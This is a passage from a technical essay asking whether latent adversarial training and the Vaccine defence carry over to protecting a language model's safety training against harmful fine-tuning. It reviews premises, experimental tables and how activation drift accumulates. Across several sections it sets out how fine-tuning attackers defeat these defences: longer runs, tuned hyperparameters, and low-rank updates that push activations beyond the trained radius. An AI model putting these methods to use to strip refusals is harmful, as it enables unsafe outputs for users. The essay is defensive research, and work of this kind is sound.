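where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To imitate a change in W_g by shifting the step's input h, one would need a Δh with W_g·Δh = ΔW_g·h. In Llama-3-8B, that is 14,336 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so there is usually no exact solution. A shift to the step's output can always match the change. Adila and colleagues also show that a change in W_d adds a term that has no counterpart when one shifts the input. They recommend applying shifts after the whole layer, where these also capture changes to attention.

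They then tested how well activation changes can replace fine-tuning. At every layer, they added a small trained function that uses the current activation to compute a shift. Across six reasoning and comprehension benchmarks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. So on these tasks, activation changes can achieve most of what fine-tuning does. The experiment did not limit the size of the shifts, so we can't tell whether they would have fitted inside the ε-ball that LAT uses. Adila and colleagues also caution that their theory covers only small changes.

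A toy example from the same work shows how fine-tuning and steering differ. A model computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning that rescales F gives x + a·F(x), and steering that rescales the whole activation gives b·(x + F(x)). The original outputs for 1 and −1 are 2 and −1. Fine-tuning with a = 4 changes the 2 to 5, but no choice of a can change the −1. Steering with b = 2.5 also changes the 2 to 5, and it changes the −1 to −2.5. An attacker who picks a separate δ for each input could produce any of these outputs.

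### Comparing the two attackers

The table compares the attacker that LAT simulates with one who fine-tunes the model. Its left column uses the settings Sheshadri and colleagues chose for their refusal experiments.

| | Activation attacker in LAT | Fine-tuning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of change | A new δ for each example | One Δθ for all inputs |
| Limit on the change | Length ε at each defended layer | Training budget |
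| Layers | Four | Any or all |
| Token positions | The prompt only | All, including the model's answer |
| Layers after the change | Keep their old weights | Can change as well |

The activation attacker has the advantage of being able to choose a new δ each time. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a study of image classifiers, similarly distinguishes perturbing inputs, which finds a "local" worst case for each example, from perturbing weights, which finds a "global" one for many examples together.

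To see what this freedom is worth, suppose that a weight attacker may change only one matrix and must keep the shift within ε on every input. Let Hᵢ(δ) be the harm on input i when the matrix's output shifts by δ. Then

max over ΔW of Σᵢ Hᵢ(ΔW·xᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of Hᵢ(δᵢ) ]

because the right-hand side uses the most harmful shift for each input separately. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request only when the shift is (1, 0). An activation attacker can make it comply on both (3, 4) and (−3, −4). No ΔW can, since whatever it does to one input, it does the reverse to the other. An attacker who also changes the bias can get round this.

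Real fine-tuning attackers don't face those restrictions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which proposes a defence against them, limits the attacker's computing power, for example to 500 training steps, but not how far the weights or activations move. Fine-tuning can also change the layers that process a shifted activation, so the same activation leads to a different output.

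Neither threat model contains the other. An activation attacker can give two identical activations different shifts, which no weight change can do. A fine-tuning attacker can shift an activation by more than ε, or leave it where it was and change the layers that take it as input. A test against one attacker therefore can't replace a test against the other. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark includes both kinds of attack and treats them as separate families.

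Training for one kind of robustness can even weaken the other. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training image classifiers against large weight perturbations made them less robust to altered images, apparently because the network had to divide its capacity between the two. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), adversarial training made a small handwritten-digit classifier more robust to altered images but more sensitive to hardware faults that set some of its weights to zero, though the results varied considerably between runs. Neither study involved hidden-layer perturbations or fine-tuning, so they are only weak evidence about LAT.

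### Five premises for transfer

There are conditions under which robustness to activation perturbations would carry over to fine-tuning. Let x be a prompt again, and write θ′ for the fine-tuned weights θ + Δθ. With a single defended layer, the drift there is

d(x) = f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ)

The argument has five premises:

1. Drift at the defended layer stays within the trained radius, so ‖d(x)‖ ≤ ε for every prompt x.
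2. The downstream layers are unchanged, so g(h; θ′) = g(h; θ) for every activation h.
3. The token positions that LAT perturbed include all those where drift affects the output.
4. Training found the worst perturbations within the radius for each training prompt, and the finished model is safe under them.
5. The training prompts cover later prompts. If the model is safe under every perturbation within the radius on the training prompts, it is also safe under every such perturbation on the prompts people send later.

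To see that the conclusion follows, start with the fine-tuned model's output on any prompt x:

g(f(x; θ′); θ′) = g(f(x; θ′); θ) = g(f(x; θ) + d(x); θ)

The first step replaces the new downstream weights with the old ones, which premise 2 allows. The second uses the definition of drift. The fine-tuned model therefore gives the same output as the original model with d(x) added to its activations. By premise 3, we can ignore any drift at positions that LAT did not perturb, because it doesn't affect the output. What remains is no longer than ε by premise 1, so it is one of the perturbations that LAT trained against. The original model is safe under all of these on the training prompts, by premise 4, and on x, by premise 5. Hence

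harm(x, g(f(x; θ′); θ′)) ≤ φ

If the first three premises hold for every update in R(B), the model is robust to fine-tuning within the budget B.

Defending several layers, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Suppose fine-tuning changes weights between layers 8 and 16. We can treat those changes as an extra perturbation at layer 16, equal to the difference between the outputs of the new and old layers 9 to 16 on the same activations. The argument still works if the extra perturbation at each defended layer is within that layer's ε and LAT prepared the model for all of them at once. The last defended layer in the Llama-3-8B experiments was layer 30, so only the computation after it would have to remain unchanged.

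A developer can make premises 4 and 5 more plausible with a better search and more varied prompts, although LAT has had trouble with both premises even when the weights are unchanged. Once the weights are public, the attacker controls whether the other three premises hold, because fine-tuning can push activations beyond ε, change the downstream layers, and act at token positions that LAT never perturbed.

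The five premises are sufficient for safety, but not necessary. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* notes that in ReLU networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The activations between the two layers become ten times as large, which can take them far outside any reasonable ε, and the downstream weights change too. The first two premises therefore fail, yet the model is exactly as safe as before. When a premise fails, the argument no longer guarantees safety, and only testing the fine-tuned model can show whether it is still safe.

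## The case that activation robustness carries over to fine-tuning

A developer could try to design safety training so that the five premises hold. The training would perturb activations at every layer, so that the effect of a weight change anywhere in the model resembles a perturbation the model was trained to withstand. The perturbation radius would be large enough to cover the activation shifts that fine-tuning produces. Huang and colleagues built Vaccine on roughly this idea for providers of fine-tuning services, who can apply it during safety training (the alignment stage), before customers upload data that may include harmful examples.

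### Drift as an explanation of lost safety

Huang and colleagues investigated why harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers, then fine-tuned it to label sentences as positive or negative (the SST-2 task), with some harmful examples mixed into the data. They ran the safety data through both versions and measured drift as the L2 distance between their attention-layer outputs. With more harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, drift was larger and the model gave harmful answers more often. In a single training run, drift began to rise around step 1,000, and the loss on the safety data began to rise around step 1,500.

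Huang and colleagues conjectured that drift broke the safety training, because a shifted activation "may no longer encode the right information of the input". If so, a model that tolerates shifted activations should also tolerate fine-tuning. Others have adopted this explanation. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) attributes silent safety failures to activations that shift during fine-tuning, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes the neighbourhood that Vaccine trains on as exactly where later harmful fine-tuning would explore.

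In one case, the argument needs very little to work. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the attention weights, which is also where Huang and colleagues placed the LoRA matrices for safety training. Let a be the original attention step in some layer, a′ the fine-tuned one, and h′ the activations that reach it in the fine-tuned model. Then

a′(h′) = a(h′) + δ, where δ = a′(h′) − a(h′)

The same holds at every layer, so the fine-tuned model computes exactly what the original would compute with one such δ added to each attention output. If safety training covered perturbations of all the attention outputs at once, at every token position, we no longer need to assume that the later layers keep their old weights. The fine-tuned model is safe as long as the δs together fit inside the trained radius, the search found the worst perturbations, and the training prompts were representative.

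### How Vaccine trains a model

Each training step runs the model twice on a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers. The first pass computes the gradient gₗ of the loss with respect to the attention output of each layer l. Vaccine then sets the perturbation at that layer to

δₗ = ρ · gₗ / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²)

where L is the number of layers. The second pass adds these perturbations, computes the loss again and updates the weights to reduce it.

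The squared lengths of the perturbations across all layers add up to ρ², where ρ is the radius. If the gradients in a 32-layer model were equally long and ρ were 2, each layer would get a perturbation of length about 0.35. In practice, layers where the loss is more sensitive get larger perturbations.

These would be the worst possible perturbations if the loss were a linear function of the activations. The loss would then rise by the sum of the dot products δₗ · gₗ, which can't exceed ρ times the length of the combined gradient, and these perturbations reach that maximum. The real loss is curved, so the ball may contain a worse perturbation.

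The LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues used for refusals perturbs four layers, while Vaccine perturbs every layer under one shared radius. Vaccine also differs in being untargeted and in taking a single search step, which always goes to the edge of the ball. The second pass roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B. Huang and colleagues recognise that LAT and Vaccine address the same optimisation problem, but they see LAT as a way to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning and Vaccine as a way to prepare it beforehand. They leave open whether a longer search would protect better than one step.

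### How much protection Vaccine gives

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned one copy of Llama-2-7B with Vaccine and another with ordinary supervised training. They then fine-tuned both for 20 passes over 1,000 samples, varying the share that were harmful, and sent each model 500 new harmful requests. They evaluated the answers with an automated classifier.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary alignment | Harmful answers, Vaccine | Difference (points) |
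|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 7.6 |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 3.4 |

Vaccine did better in every row, but much of its advantage is present even without harmful fine-tuning data. Going from 0% to 5% harmful data raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.4 points for Vaccine and 4.0 for ordinary alignment, which looks like resistance. But going from 0% to 20% raised it by 14.2 points for Vaccine and 11.4 for ordinary alignment. With 500 requests, two equally harmful models can easily differ by up to about 6 points by chance, so the gap in the last row may not be real.

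More fine-tuning data also weakened the protection. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine's advantage was 8.2 points at 500 samples and 10.0 at 1,000, but only about 6 at 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500. After 2,000 samples, 51.4% of the Vaccine model's answers were harmful, close to the ordinary model's 52.8% after 1,000. On these figures, Vaccine roughly doubled the data an attacker needed, which is the weak kind of resistance.

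A more basic problem is that the experiment didn't start with a model that was robust to activation perturbations. The Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of requests before any customer fine-tuning. It already fails at δ = 0, so it isn't robust at any radius, and the experiment can't test whether activation robustness carries over to fine-tuning.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Vaccine's first author, ran a better test in *Targeted Vaccine*. They aligned Llama-2-7B on an enriched version of the same safety data. After harmless fine-tuning, the model gave 1.2% harmful answers with Vaccine and 1.0% with ordinary alignment. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the rates were 45.7% and 71.9%. At 40%, they were 59.9% and 79.2%. Because the two models were about equally safe after harmless fine-tuning, a safer starting point can't explain Vaccine's advantage. I know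 of no better evidence for the view that activation robustness carries over to fine-tuning.

Two independent groups have also retested Vaccine. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, used Llama-3-8B and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, used Llama-3.1-8B and SST-2. The table compares all four tests at 10% harmful data, listing the figure for ordinary alignment first and Vaccine second.

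| Test | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 55.2% → 48.2% | 94.4% → 93.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 30.9% → 23.8% | 95.0% → 92.0% |
| Ham and colleagues | 16.2% → 5.4% | 39.9% → 23.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | 67.8% → 61.4% | 94.6% → 92.6% |

Vaccine reduced harmful answers by 6 to 11 points in all four tests, so the effect is probably real. But the largest reduction came with a large loss of accuracy, so in that test Vaccine may have made the model worse at learning anything, harmful or not. The protection also does not last through longer training. When Lu and colleagues extended training to 50 passes, models with any of the existing defences they tested gave more than 30% harmful answers within the first ten passes. Hossain and colleagues, whose toolkit includes Targeted Vaccine, found that defences of this type largely fail once the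 attacker searches for good training settings.

### What a larger ball buys

If Vaccine falls short because fine-tuning pushes activations out of the ball, the obvious remedy is a larger ball. Huang and colleagues tried six radii:

| Radius ρ | Harmful answers | Task accuracy | Loss on safety data after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% | 0.0300 |
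| 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% | 0.0089 |

Increasing the radius ρ a thousandfold cut harmful answers by 10.2 points and task accuracy by 5.4 points. The tradeoff worsens as the radius grows. Going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 2 cut harmful answers by 5.4 points and accuracy by 0.8, whereas going from ρ = 5 to ρ = 10 cut harmful answers by only 2.0 points and accuracy by 3.8. The six settings tested don't establish what would happen at ρ = 50, but the trend gives little reason to expect a model that is both safe and useful there.

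Huang and colleagues also tried random noise in place of the gradient-based perturbations. At the highest noise level, only 16.6% of the model's answers were harmful, but its accuracy fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing on a task with two possible labels. Large perturbations can therefore reduce harmful answers by damaging the model's general ability.

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the drift explanation. Between ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the loss on the safety data fell by 83%, so the model preserved its trained answers far better, but it still gave harmful answers to 54.4% of new requests at both settings. Over that range, preserving behaviour on the training prompts did not make the model safer on others.

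A larger radius also doesn't reliably help in Targeted Vaccine, a variant of the method. At radii of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, Liu and colleagues measured harmful answer rates of 14.8%, 16.2%, 15.0%, 19.8%, 10.6% and 16.6%, respectively.

### Which layers to perturb

Targeted Vaccine began with the surprising result that perturbing only the early layers of Llama-2-7B protected it better than perturbing all of them. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave 14.6% harmful answers when Liu and colleagues had perturbed only the first 20 or so of its 32 layers, and 23.8% when they had perturbed all 32.

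In theory, perturbing more layers can't weaken the guarantee. A joint ball over 32 layers contains every perturbation in a ball of the same radius over the first 20, because the perturbations to the other 12 can be zero. But Vaccine trains on only one perturbation per batch. Its total length is fixed, so perturbing the last layers more means perturbing the earlier ones less, and the model is trained less against large shifts there. The result therefore suggests that one gradient step poorly approximates the worst case over the whole ball.

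Liu and colleagues also found that the last ten layers had relatively small gradients on harmful examples. At each training step, their method draws eight layers at random, favouring those with larger gradients on these examples, and perturbs and trains only those eight. With 20% harmful data, 30.3% of answers were harmful, compared with 45.7% for Vaccine. Some of this improvement may come from training fewer weights at a time rather than from better-placed perturbations.

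### Whether drift causes the harm

Drift and harmful answers rise together, but this doesn't show that drift causes the harmful answers, because the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning could produce both. In Huang and colleagues' training run, drift climbed before the loss did, which fits either explanation. One of their comparisons also counts against a simple link between the amount of drift and the amount of harm. A copy of Llama-2-7B without safety training drifted less during fine-tuning than the aligned copy, yet 77.6% of its answers were harmful when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

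A stronger test is to limit activation drift during harmful fine-tuning and see whether the model stays safe. LDIFS does this by penalising the distance between a model's current and original activations. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) introduced it for image models, and studies including *Antidote* (2024) have used it against harmful fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues found that with 50% harmful data, LDIFS kept harmful answers to 14.7%, compared with 71.3% without it. But accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 15.4%, compared with 37.1% without it. LDIFS may have protected the model by preventing it from learning much at all.

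Lu and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a similar penalty. They trained an aligned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising drift at all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, average drift stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Drift also remained below the level that ordinary training on SST-2 produced. They conclude that the size of the drift is "decoupled from safety".

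The experiment is good evidence that total drift does not determine harm. The comparison with SST-2 is weaker evidence, because training on harmless data can also damage safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training, still led to attack success rates above 52%.

The experiment also leaves the formal argument for transfer standing. Lu and colleagues attacked an ordinary aligned model, not one trained to tolerate perturbations, and a penalty does not guarantee that drift stays within any given radius. Nor can we compare a drift of 35 directly with Vaccine's ρ. Drift at a layer has two parts:

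a′(h′) − a(h) = [a′(h′) − a(h′)] + [a(h′) − a(h)]

The first bracket is the shift that this layer's changed weights add, which Vaccine's perturbations imitate. The second is the effect of shifts in earlier layers. A small shift in an early layer can grow as it passes through the model, so large drift doesn't prove that fine-tuning has left the trained ball.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues penalised drift at one layer at a time, using the final token of eight harmful prompts. After harmful fine-tuning, 76.8% of answers were harmful with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% with it at layer 30, and 5.8% with it at layer 32, the last layer. Only a fixed matrix converts the last layer's activation into scores for the next token, so holding that activation in place nearly fixes the output. When the penalty was at an earlier layer, the layers after it could learn to compensate.

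### Drift in a particular direction

Total distance weights all directions equally, but ablating the refusal direction alone can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A more plausible version of the drift explanation is therefore that fine-tuning shifts activations along that direction.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this by intervention in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They recomputed the refusal direction during fine-tuning and found that it rotated, most sharply in the first pass through the data. They then penalized changes in r̂ · h, the component of each activation along the original refusal direction, but did not penalize changes in the other components. On Llama-2-7B, with 100 harmful examples among more than 16,000 harmless ones, the penalty lowered the average attack success rate from 67.1% to 56.0%. A stronger penalty confined to the early part of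 training lowered it to 39.8%. Accuracy on the reasoning task was 66.8%, compared with 66.6% without a penalty, so a general failure to learn can't explain the improvement.

Movement along the refusal direction is therefore likely part of the cause, but probably not all of it, since the attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possible failures. Activations on harmful prompts may leave the region that triggers refusal, or the region itself may change. Training against activation perturbations addresses the first failure more directly than the second.

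Evidence from models that others have fine-tuned is less favourable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of 20 such models with those of their original versions at one middle layer. The cosine similarity between old and new directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among models derived from one small Llama model, but it was only weakly associated with loss of safety. Some models had lost safety although their refusal direction had barely changed.

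Drift may also be partly a symptom of lost refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents a defence for code-writing models that does not try to control the angles of activations. Harmful fine-tuning rotated the models' harmfulness-related activations by an average of 54.4° without the defence and 20.4° with it. The defence also restored most of the lost probability that an answer would open with a refusal. If preserving refusals by other means reduces drift, then less drift in a Vaccine model does not establish that tolerance of drift protected it.

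## How fine-tuning can move activations beyond the trained radius

The argument for transfer holds only if activation drift at a defended layer stays within the trained radius ε on every prompt and after every weight update that the budget allows. In the Vaccine experiments, drift rose as harmful fine-tuning went on. It could still level off before exceeding ε, so the argument depends on whether anything would keep it within that limit.

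### Nothing in the loss limits drift

Someone who fine-tunes a model on prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ normally minimises

L(θ′) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ′)

This loss depends only on the fine-tuned model's output probabilities, not on ε or the original activations f(x; θ). Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one moves the activations by 1 and the other by 100.

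Some common training settings reduce drift. Learning-rate schedules usually shrink the steps towards the end of a run. With LoRA, weight decay pulls the trained numbers towards zero, which shrinks the correction BA and moves the model back towards its released weights. But neither effect is triggered when drift reaches ε, and an attacker who has the weights chooses both settings. If each step moved an activation by 0.01 in a constant direction, drift would reach a radius of 2 after 200 steps, and the runs that Zloczower and colleagues tested lasted 3,375 steps.

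When LAT works well, harmful fine-tuning can succeed in only a few ways. Suppose that under every perturbation in the ball, the defended model gives the opening words of a harmful answer a probability of at most 0.01. The loss on those words is then at least −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If a fine-tuning run lowers it to 1, the run must have pushed activations out of the ball, changed what the downstream layers do, or changed activations at token positions that LAT did not perturb. We can't tell from this calculation which of these happened.

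By the same reasoning, LAT could slow an attack. If the harmful loss is nearly flat inside the ball, its gradient is small and early training makes little progress. Zloczower and colleagues describe this as one possible mechanism, in which continued training eventually brings the model to a steeper region. They class Vaccine among the defences that protect a bounded region around the released model, and note that nothing enforces the protection after release.

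They also tested Vaccine on a Llama-2-7B chat model that started out safe, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.013. After three passes through the harmful data at the highest of three learning rates, the score was 0.393, and accuracy on general benchmarks had risen from 0.451 to 0.537. Zloczower and colleagues attribute such failures to training that moves the model out of the protected region. However, they didn't measure activations, so changes in the downstream layers could explain the result equally well. Akram and colleagues, who assume that harmful fine-tuning stays in the trained neighbourhood, didn't measure activations either, and they tested each defence on only ten prompts in a single run.

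### How small shifts add up across layers

Even if fine-tuning changes each layer only slightly, the drift at a defended layer can be large, because it includes the effects of all the layers before it. Let Tₗ be the computation of layer l in the original model, including the addition to the residual stream, and T′ₗ the same layer after fine-tuning. Write hₗ and h′ₗ for the original and fine-tuned models' activations after that layer, taken over all token positions together because attention mixes positions. The layer's own shift is

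sₗ = T′ₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − Tₗ(h′ₗ₋₁)

which is the difference that the layer's new weights make to the activations it now receives. The drift after layer l, dₗ = h′ₗ − hₗ, is this shift plus the drift from earlier layers as the original layer l would pass it on. Let Kₗ be the layer's gain, meaning the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two activations. Then

‖dₗ‖ ≤ ‖sₗ‖ + Kₗ · ‖dₗ₋₁‖

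Applying this inequality at every layer up to a defended layer D gives

‖d_D‖ ≤ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ‖ · Kⱼ₊₁ · Kⱼ₊₂ · … · K_D

At worst, each layer's own shift is multiplied by the gains of the layers between it and the defended layer, and the drift is the sum of these products. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) similarly considers networks with perturbations at several layers, and defines an accumulated perturbation at the last hidden layer that results from passing all the earlier perturbations forward.

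For example, suppose eight layers each add a shift of 0.3, all in the same direction, and each layer stretches the drift it receives by a factor of 1.1. After the eighth layer, the drift is

0.3 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 3.4

If LAT trained the model against perturbations of up to 2, the drift first exceeds that bound at the sixth layer, where it reaches 2.3, even though no single layer has added more than 0.3.

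This is a worst case, and the result depends heavily on the relative directions of the shifts. The table varies only these directions and keeps the lengths and gains the same. It assumes that each layer stretches all differences equally without rotating them.

| Directions of the eight shifts | Drift after eight layers | Inside a ball of radius 2? |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3.43 | No |
| All at right angles to one another | 1.24 | Yes |
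| Each opposite to the one before | 0.16 | Yes |

With shifts at right angles, it would take 13 layers to pass a radius of 2.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning on reasoning tasks moved models' activations on harmful prompts along a direction associated with safety. Activations shifted substantially at individual layers, but these shifts partly cancelled across layers. This is only indirect evidence about total drift, since it concerns one component of the activations. Even so, the prompts whose activations moved further from the safety direction also showed a larger loss of safety.

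The gain also depends on direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) approximates the effect of a shift δ at one layer on the final residual stream as J·δ, where J is a matrix computed from the base model. Only shifts along the direction that J stretches most receive the full gain. In an unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues placed perturbations two layers before the layer that their unlearning method targets, and had to use a smaller ε there for the model to unlearn. This is consistent with amplification between layers, but they did not measure the gain.

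Defending more layers leaves fewer terms in the sum, because only the change added since the previous defended layer counts against each ε. The eight-layer example covers the same number of layers as the interval between defended layers 8 and 16.

Accumulation is even less of a problem for Vaccine, at least when fine-tuning changes only attention weights, because each layer's own shift then counts separately. Thirty-two shifts of 0.3 have a combined length of 0.3 × √32 ≈ 1.7, which fits inside a joint ball of radius 2. Accumulation is therefore a stronger objection to LAT at a few layers than to training that perturbs every layer.

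### Why length is a poor measure of meaning

Drift may be harmless outside the ball and serious inside it, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose that across ordinary prompts, activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A shift of 3 along the first direction is well within normal variation but falls outside a ball of radius 2. A shift of 1 along the second falls inside the ball, even though it is ten standard deviations from normal.

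An experiment with image generators shows that the effect of an activation perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found vectors that imitate the effect of reinforcement learning when added to a model's activations. Adding these vectors raised the base model's PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like its images, by 1.4 points, while adding random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7 points.

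The choice of distance measure can reverse a result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied how distances in activation space relate to how "evil" a fine-tuned model's answers are. In a Gemma 3 model trained on insecure code, activations from different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction but differed widely in length. Euclidean distance therefore mostly tracked activation length, with a correlation of 0.99, and its relationship with evil answers had the opposite sign from cosine distance's. The Gemma model trained on bad medical advice did not show this pattern.

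One remedy is to measure perturbations in a whitened space, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If σᵢ is the standard deviation along direction i and δᵢ is the component of the perturbation along it, the limit becomes

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ / σᵢ)²) ≤ ε

After whitening, the shift of 3 in the imaginary example has length 0.3 and the shift of 1 has length 10, so a ball of radius 2 contains the ordinary shift but not the abnormal one.

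Sheshadri and colleagues tried this while training Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. They computed the main directions of variation in the activations on Harry Potter text and on generic rewrites of it. Then they searched for perturbations in the whitened space and converted them back before adding them to the residual stream. The table compares this experiment with their standard one. Except for MMLU, the scores measure how much the model revealed about Harry Potter under different kinds of prompt, so lower is better.

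| | Standard set-up, without LAT | Standard set-up, with LAT | Whitened set-up, without LAT | Whitened set-up, with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Summary of the series in the prompt | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Opening lines of the first book in the prompt | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
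| MMLU | 0.456 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.440 |

With a summary in the prompt, LAT reduced the revealed knowledge by 66% in the standard set-up and by 8% in the whitened one. LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points in the standard set-up and raised it by 0.8 points in the whitened one, so the two LAT models ended up almost level. The improvement in general ability is therefore visible only relative to the models without LAT.

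It is hard to say how much of this comes from the shape of the ball, because the whitened experiment also trained a rank-64 LoRA on every linear layer, and the models without LAT differ between the two set-ups. Sheshadri and colleagues tested these models with prompts, not with further fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a whitened ball would contain more of the drift.

### Small and low-rank updates

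One objection is that fine-tuning barely changes a model, so activations should drift little. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) supports this. It found little difference at any layer between the patterns of neuron activity in pretrained and fine-tuned models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, and concluded that fine-tuning makes "only marginal changes confined to some small specific subspaces".

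But a change confined to a small subspace can still be large for the inputs that lie in it. Consider a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.02. Its Frobenius norm is about 82, so an update ΔW with norm 0.8 changes it by only 1%. Let the input x have length 40. If the update is spread randomly over the whole matrix, it shifts the output by about

0.8 × 40 / √4,096 = 0.5

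If the update has rank one and x points in the direction it acts on, the shift is 0.8 × 40 = 32. A rank-16 update of the same norm that acts equally strongly in 16 directions can produce a shift of at most 8. For a fixed norm, a lower rank therefore allows a larger shift on particular inputs. These inputs may well include harmful prompts, because harmful fine-tuning trains on such prompts.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that the size of a weight update does not determine how far activations drift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, and measured the Euclidean drift in activations at the last token of each prompt. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet it produced less drift on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

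The paper attributes the smaller drift on harmless prompts to the directions of the updates. LoRA's main input directions were nearly orthogonal to those of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1, while similarities for full fine-tuning were generally above 0.4. The experiment trained models to refuse, and we can't assume that training them to comply would produce the same pattern. Still, the results show that a developer who measures drift only on harmless prompts could miss most of it.

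Lu and colleagues penalised the distance between the current and original weights during harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty kept that distance below 1, whereas unpenalised training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful fine-tuning, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

They also restricted harmful fine-tuning to rank-one updates in randomly chosen subspaces. In all eight trials, more than 65% of the resulting model's answers were harmful. The updates were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.01 in absolute value, so blocking a few known directions in weight space would probably not stop such attacks.

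These two experiments refute the idea that small or low-rank updates are safe. They don't show that the updates moved activations beyond a trained radius, because Lu and colleagues did not report drift for either experiment and did not start from a LAT-trained model.

### Measurements of drift

Researchers have argued against the premise that drift stays within ε, but none appear to have published measurements comparing drift in a LAT-trained model with the ε used in training.

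The closest measurement comes from Lu and colleagues, who recorded a drift of about 35 during harmful fine-tuning, even with a penalty on drift. This is nearly six times the limit of 6.0 in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, but the drift is not directly comparable with that limit or with Vaccine's radius. The drift is an average over layers, whereas the limit of 6.0 applies to a perturbation at each of four places. The two studies may also have measured length differently. A shift of 1 at each of 100 token positions has length 1 if we measure each position separately, but length 10 if we measure the whole prompt together.

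Most other studies report something that understates the length of drift. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on unfamiliar facts for 100 passes and tracked its layer-14 activations for entities outside the training data. The average cosine distance from the original activations reached about 11%. With self-distillation, which reduces such changes, it stayed near 5%. We can convert a cosine distance c into a minimum drift. The angle between the old and new activations has cosine 1 − c, and the shortest shift that turns an activation h through that angle has length

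‖h‖ · √(1 − (1 − c)²)

For c = 0.11, this is 46% of the activation's length, and for c = 0.05 it is 31%. Drift of 46% would move the activation outside a ball of radius 6.0 if its original length was more than about 13. In one comparison of layers, Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' length. Under that rule, the same drift would exceed ε if the proportion was below 0.46. The model in the hallucination study was not LAT-trained, and 100 passes is a long run, so these figures indicate only the scale of the drift.

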